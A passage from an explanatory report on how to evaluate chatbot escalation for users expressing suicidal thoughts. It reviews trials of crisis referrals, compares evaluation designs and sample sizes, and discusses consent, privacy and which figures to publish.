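Changing what people do may not reduce harm either. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a review, describes a study in which only 41.9% of 654 callers followed through after an American suicide helpline referred them to health care. The review found only one randomised trial that measured the later effects of calling a crisis line. A chatbot that persuades more people to call probably does some good, but the number of lives this saves is unknown.

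### What users do after a referral

The closest thing to a trial of AI escalation took place in 2017 on Koko, an app where users help each other with stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko's classifiers and moderators had identified as possible crises. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked half of the users how likely they were to use these services, and those who weren't "very likely" to got a menu of common worries with a short answer to each. For example, someone afraid that a helpline would call the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

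Several hours later, 48.9% of the users in the group with the menu said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of users answered the follow-up questions. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the rates are 20.5% and 16.1%, respectively.

The self-reports may also be unreliable. Among users who told Koko that it had misclassified them, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues plausibly suggest that some of these users really were in crisis, but others may have said yes without contacting anyone.

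*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial that recorded what people did instead of asking them. The 1,222 participants were visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in contacting the helpline. Each was randomly assigned to read either a message tailored to their reason for not calling or the usual general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given the general advice clicked the link to the helpline, so the tailored message made no clear difference.

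Yet people who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later. If the study had measured only intentions, the message would have appeared to succeed. Clicks are better evidence, but they miss anyone who phoned the next day, and Van der Burgt and colleagues couldn't check for those calls because the helpline is anonymous.

People may engage with an automated message and still ignore its advice. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) adapted Koko's approach for 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts. The tool appeared whenever someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards, though with so few people, the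 true rate of use could be as high as about 8%.

A trial that counted only helpline calls would wrongly record a user who called their therapist instead as a failure. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it, and one found the repeated suggestion frustrating. But 60% tried a coping skill, sought professional care or talked to someone they knew. The survey had no comparison group, so some of them might have done the same without a chatbot.

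Almost no evidence shows whether escalation affects harm. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the companion chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. That figure relies on users' own accounts of what would have happened without Replika, and the survey didn't test escalation.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or help-seeking, and none on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. No published study of young people or adults appears to have measured whether moving a distressed user to another model changes what they do next or whether they come to harm. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*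 likewise reported that nobody had published data on whether the helpline numbers at the top of Google's search results change how many people call.

### Five designs, from least to most effort

Before launching escalation, the service can run the detector on conversations without acting on the scores. Reviewers then label samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. This measures the base rate, sensitivity and precision, but it can't show whether escalation helps anyone.

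People will probably write differently once the service starts reacting to them, which would bias the results of a silent test. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that participants may under-report suicidal thoughts if they expect someone to intervene, although they cite mixed evidence on whether this happens. A detector could therefore do well in a silent test and worse after launch. Reviewers in a silent test will also come across people in danger. The service should decide beforehand how to respond, because it would be indefensible to record an emergency and do nothing.

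Evaluators can replay flagged conversations through both models and grade the replies, as described earlier. This estimates the escalation gain without exposing any user to the worse reply, but it can't show how the user would have answered.

Two models can give similar first replies and then behave very differently. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. In each script, the user expressed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations. But Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. A replay that graded only the first reply would have found almost no difference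 in referrals.

In longer scripted conversations, Gemini rarely asked about the user's safety after the user changed the subject, while the Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply during the user's refusals but rarely recommended outside help. Nepal and colleagues couldn't measure which approach gets people to seek help, because the scripted user refused in the same words however persuasive the reply was. Simulated patients like those that Areias and colleagues used can react to each reply, but another model generates their reactions, which may differ from a real person's. OpenAI's before-and-after figures came from real use, but they combine the effect of routing with the effects of other changes.

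A service that already escalates at a fixed score can compare users just above and just below that threshold, using the regression discontinuity method from the Stanford study. Nobody loses an escalation they would otherwise have had. However, the method works badly when the threshold is low. In the worked example, about 99 of every 100 users at the threshold are not at risk, so if escalation cut failures by 12 percentage points among people at risk, the reduction among everyone near the threshold would be only 0.12 points.

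At that threshold, the comparison is much better suited to measuring how a needless switch affects harmless users, such as whether they leave. It could show more about the benefits of notifying a relative, for which the threshold might be 20%.

The comparison is likely to be biased because a user just below the threshold on one message may exceed it on the next and get escalated anyway, which makes the two groups look too similar. Users who have learned which words trigger a switch could also word their messages to stay just below the threshold. Gallo and colleagues checked for manipulation by looking for an unusual cluster of patients on one side of the cut-off, and found none.

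When the detector fires, software can randomly assign the user to one of two acceptable responses. This balances the groups, even on characteristics that nobody measured. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)* (2023) registers a trial of this kind on RallyPoint, a social network for American servicemembers and veterans. An algorithm finds posts that show distress, and the trial tests a way to get more members to reply to them.

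The service should keep each user in the same group throughout. If it assigned each message separately, a good reply on Monday could affect what the user did after a different kind of reply on Tuesday. Koko assigned people when they signed up, which also works if both groups have the same experience until their first flag. Otherwise, the treatment could change who gets flagged.

Missing follow-up data is the most likely source of bias. If a better AI response makes people more willing to answer a survey, the people who answer in each group will no longer be comparable, even though the original groups were.

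In a **staged rollout**, the service introduces escalation to different regions in random order until every region has it. This suits changes that are hard to make for one user at a time, such as hiring a team of reviewers. The likely source of bias is other changes during the rollout. For example, if the default model improves in month six, regions that join in month eight get both escalation and the better model. Comparing regions within the same month removes the effect of changes that affect all of them equally, but not the effect of a local event, such as a widely reported suicide in one region. Random order matters because managers might otherwise start where staff are most enthusiastic.

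### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% chance of finding one when none exists (5% significance). For two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. For a fall in response failures from 20% to 8%, the calculation is

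7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.12² = 127,

or about 130 flagged conversations per group. For a fall in a rare harm from 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 people, it is

7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0008 × 0.9992) / 0.0002² ≈ 353,000,

or about 350,000 people per group. By the same formula, detecting the difference in crisis-service use that Koko's users reported would take about 460 people per group.

The harm trial needs more people because the difference it is designed to detect is 600 times smaller, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. Rare events vary less, which offsets some of the increase, but the trial still has to be almost 2,800 times as large.

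The 130 conversations must all involve real risk, since the 20% and 8% are failure rates among true cases. At 12% precision, reviewers would have to read about 1,070 flagged conversations per group to find them. The service in the worked example flags enough for both groups in less than two days, so a company can repeat this test every time it changes a model.

At the same service, a trial that measured harm would need to enroll every flagged user for 62 weeks, or longer if some users were flagged more than once. A service with 900 million weekly users and the same detector would flag enough people in half a day. For the largest companies, the main obstacle is finding out what happened to those people afterwards. If only 41% answered a follow-up survey, as at Koko, the trial would need about 850,000 people per group, and the survey still couldn't record deaths.

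Randomising regions instead of individuals makes a fall in harm harder to detect. Suppose the same 700,000 people lived in 20 regions, ten of them with escalation, and the true rate of harm varied between regions with a standard deviation of 0.3 per 1,000. The chance of detecting the fall would drop from 80% to about 25%. A staged rollout can recover some of the lost statistical power by comparing each region's rate with its own earlier rate.

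A small trial that finds no difference in harm could easily have missed a real one. With 5,000 people per group, the expected result would be five harms in one group and four in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A trial of this size would be more informative if it measured behaviour instead, provided it counted several kinds of help-seeking and checked whether users stopped confiding in the service.

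### When withholding escalation is defensible

If the target model is clearly better, withholding it hurts people. If the service in the worked example left half of its 1,350 correctly flagged users with the default model for a week, a gain of 12 percentage points would mean about 81 more people got a failed reply. A replay could establish the same gain without any of those failures, so a live trial is hard to justify if its only purpose is to measure response quality.

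Randomising is much easier to defend when both responses have passed a replay test and experts don't know which leads to better outcomes, an uncertainty researchers call *equipoise*. OpenAI was arguably in this position in October 2025, when it judged GPT-5 Instant to be as good as GPT-5 Thinking on questions involving distress. It could have randomly assigned users to either model and measured whether more of them kept talking when they got the faster reply.

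People at risk also disagree about what should happen. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked survey participants to rank six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The survey also measured how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, but only +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk.

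Those preferences don't show which reply is safer, since someone may dislike the reply that would keep them safe. Referral may also do harm. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* (2022) suggests that websites with referrals to in-person treatment could put people at greater risk of active suicidal intent, and calls for large randomised trials. If so, the group that gets less escalation could be the safer one.

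A good first trial might compare repeating a referral with asking users what is stopping them from seeking help. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots asked about such barriers in only 2% of the replies that urged outside help. Both groups should still get crisis-line details and, where the service normally provides it, an immediate human response to an imminent threat. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so a company there couldn't lawfully withhold referrals from one group.

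An independent ethics board should approve the trial before it starts, and a separate committee should be able to stop it if one group does worse. A company that skips the trial and gives everyone the new model still exposes users in crisis to an untested response, and it learns much less without a comparison group. Some people will nonetheless object to any experiment on these users.

### Consent, privacy and who holds the data

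Koko relied on its terms of service, which allowed it to collect users' posts and share them for research. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that how much users should know about such experiments is still an open question. The question became a practical problem for Koko after it tried using AI to help users give each other mental health feedback. The technology outlet Motherboard reports that this experiment was highly controversial and that Koko eventually abandoned it. In its coverage, Motherboard also questioned Koko's co-founder about a later trial of crisis referrals. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes that trial, which tested a brief intervention embedded in social media.

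The Dutch trial shows that informed consent is possible even with people who have severe suicidal thoughts. Visitors chose between joining the study and only taking the helpline's self-test, and those who joined read an information page first. However, about 37% of the people assigned to a group left before the end. A chat service could ask for consent in its settings, when most users are calm, and let them withdraw at any time. People who agree in advance may differ from those who don't, but asking in advance seems better than showing a consent form to someone in crisis.

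Stanford's ethics board did not require patient consent for the alert study. That precedent doesn't fit chat services well, because hospital patients expect staff to read their records, while many chatbot users think nobody will read what they type. Consent is even harder to arrange for teenagers, because asking a parent for permission after a flag would reveal the teenager's distress. The service would have to ask earlier, when it links the parent's account to the teenager's.

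Follow-up and anonymity also conflict. Koko and the Dutch helpline collected no identifying information, which protected users but made it impossible to check medical or death records. A harm trial could divide the information like this:

1. The company gives each consenting participant a random code. It sends the codes and treatment groups to an independent research institute, and the codes and names to a health-records office.
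2. The records office looks up deaths and hospital admissions, then sends the institute the codes and outcomes without names.
3. The institute compares the groups and publishes the totals. It never sees names or chats, and the company never learns what happened to any individual.

The list of names would be sensitive if it contained only flagged users. Adding a large random sample of consenting users who were never flagged would hide who was at risk, and might also reveal some cases the system missed. But many accounts have only an email address, so those users could be matched only if they supplied their legal names.

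Measuring helpline use is easier. A service could give each treatment group a different keyword to text to the same helpline. The helpline would report only the number of messages with each keyword. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American helpline Crisis Text Line, recommend that researchers and crisis organisations work together to track whether referred users make contact. They note that AI companies have data on how many users click on crisis resources but don't give outside researchers access. Publishing those totals would be an easy first step.

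### What to report

A company can publish the following figures without running a trial. The response times are invented for this section, and the other examples come from the worked example.

| Measure | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Definition of a true case, and whether it counts users or messages | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Sensitivity | How reviewers sampled unflagged conversations, with the margin of error | 89%, estimated from 10,000 unflagged conversations, with more taken from just below the threshold |
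| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that reviewers confirmed, in ordinary traffic | 12% |
| Escalation gain | Failure rates of both models on the same flagged conversations, and who graded them | 20% − 8% = 12 percentage points |
| Time to response | Median and slowest tenth for each target, counted from the first message that showed risk | Reviewer: median 40 minutes, slowest tenth over 3 hours |
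| False escalations | Number per thousand users in a stated period | 10 per thousand users a week |
| Results by language and age | All of the above for each group, with the number of true cases | Separate figures for Spanish speakers and for under-18s |

Overall figures can hide serious failures in smaller groups. If 2% of the service's users wrote in Spanish, with the same base rate, only about 30 would be true cases each week. Catching 27 of the 30 would suggest a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 73% and 98%. The service should combine several months of data for such groups and publish the margin of error. It should also withhold very small counts that could identify someone.
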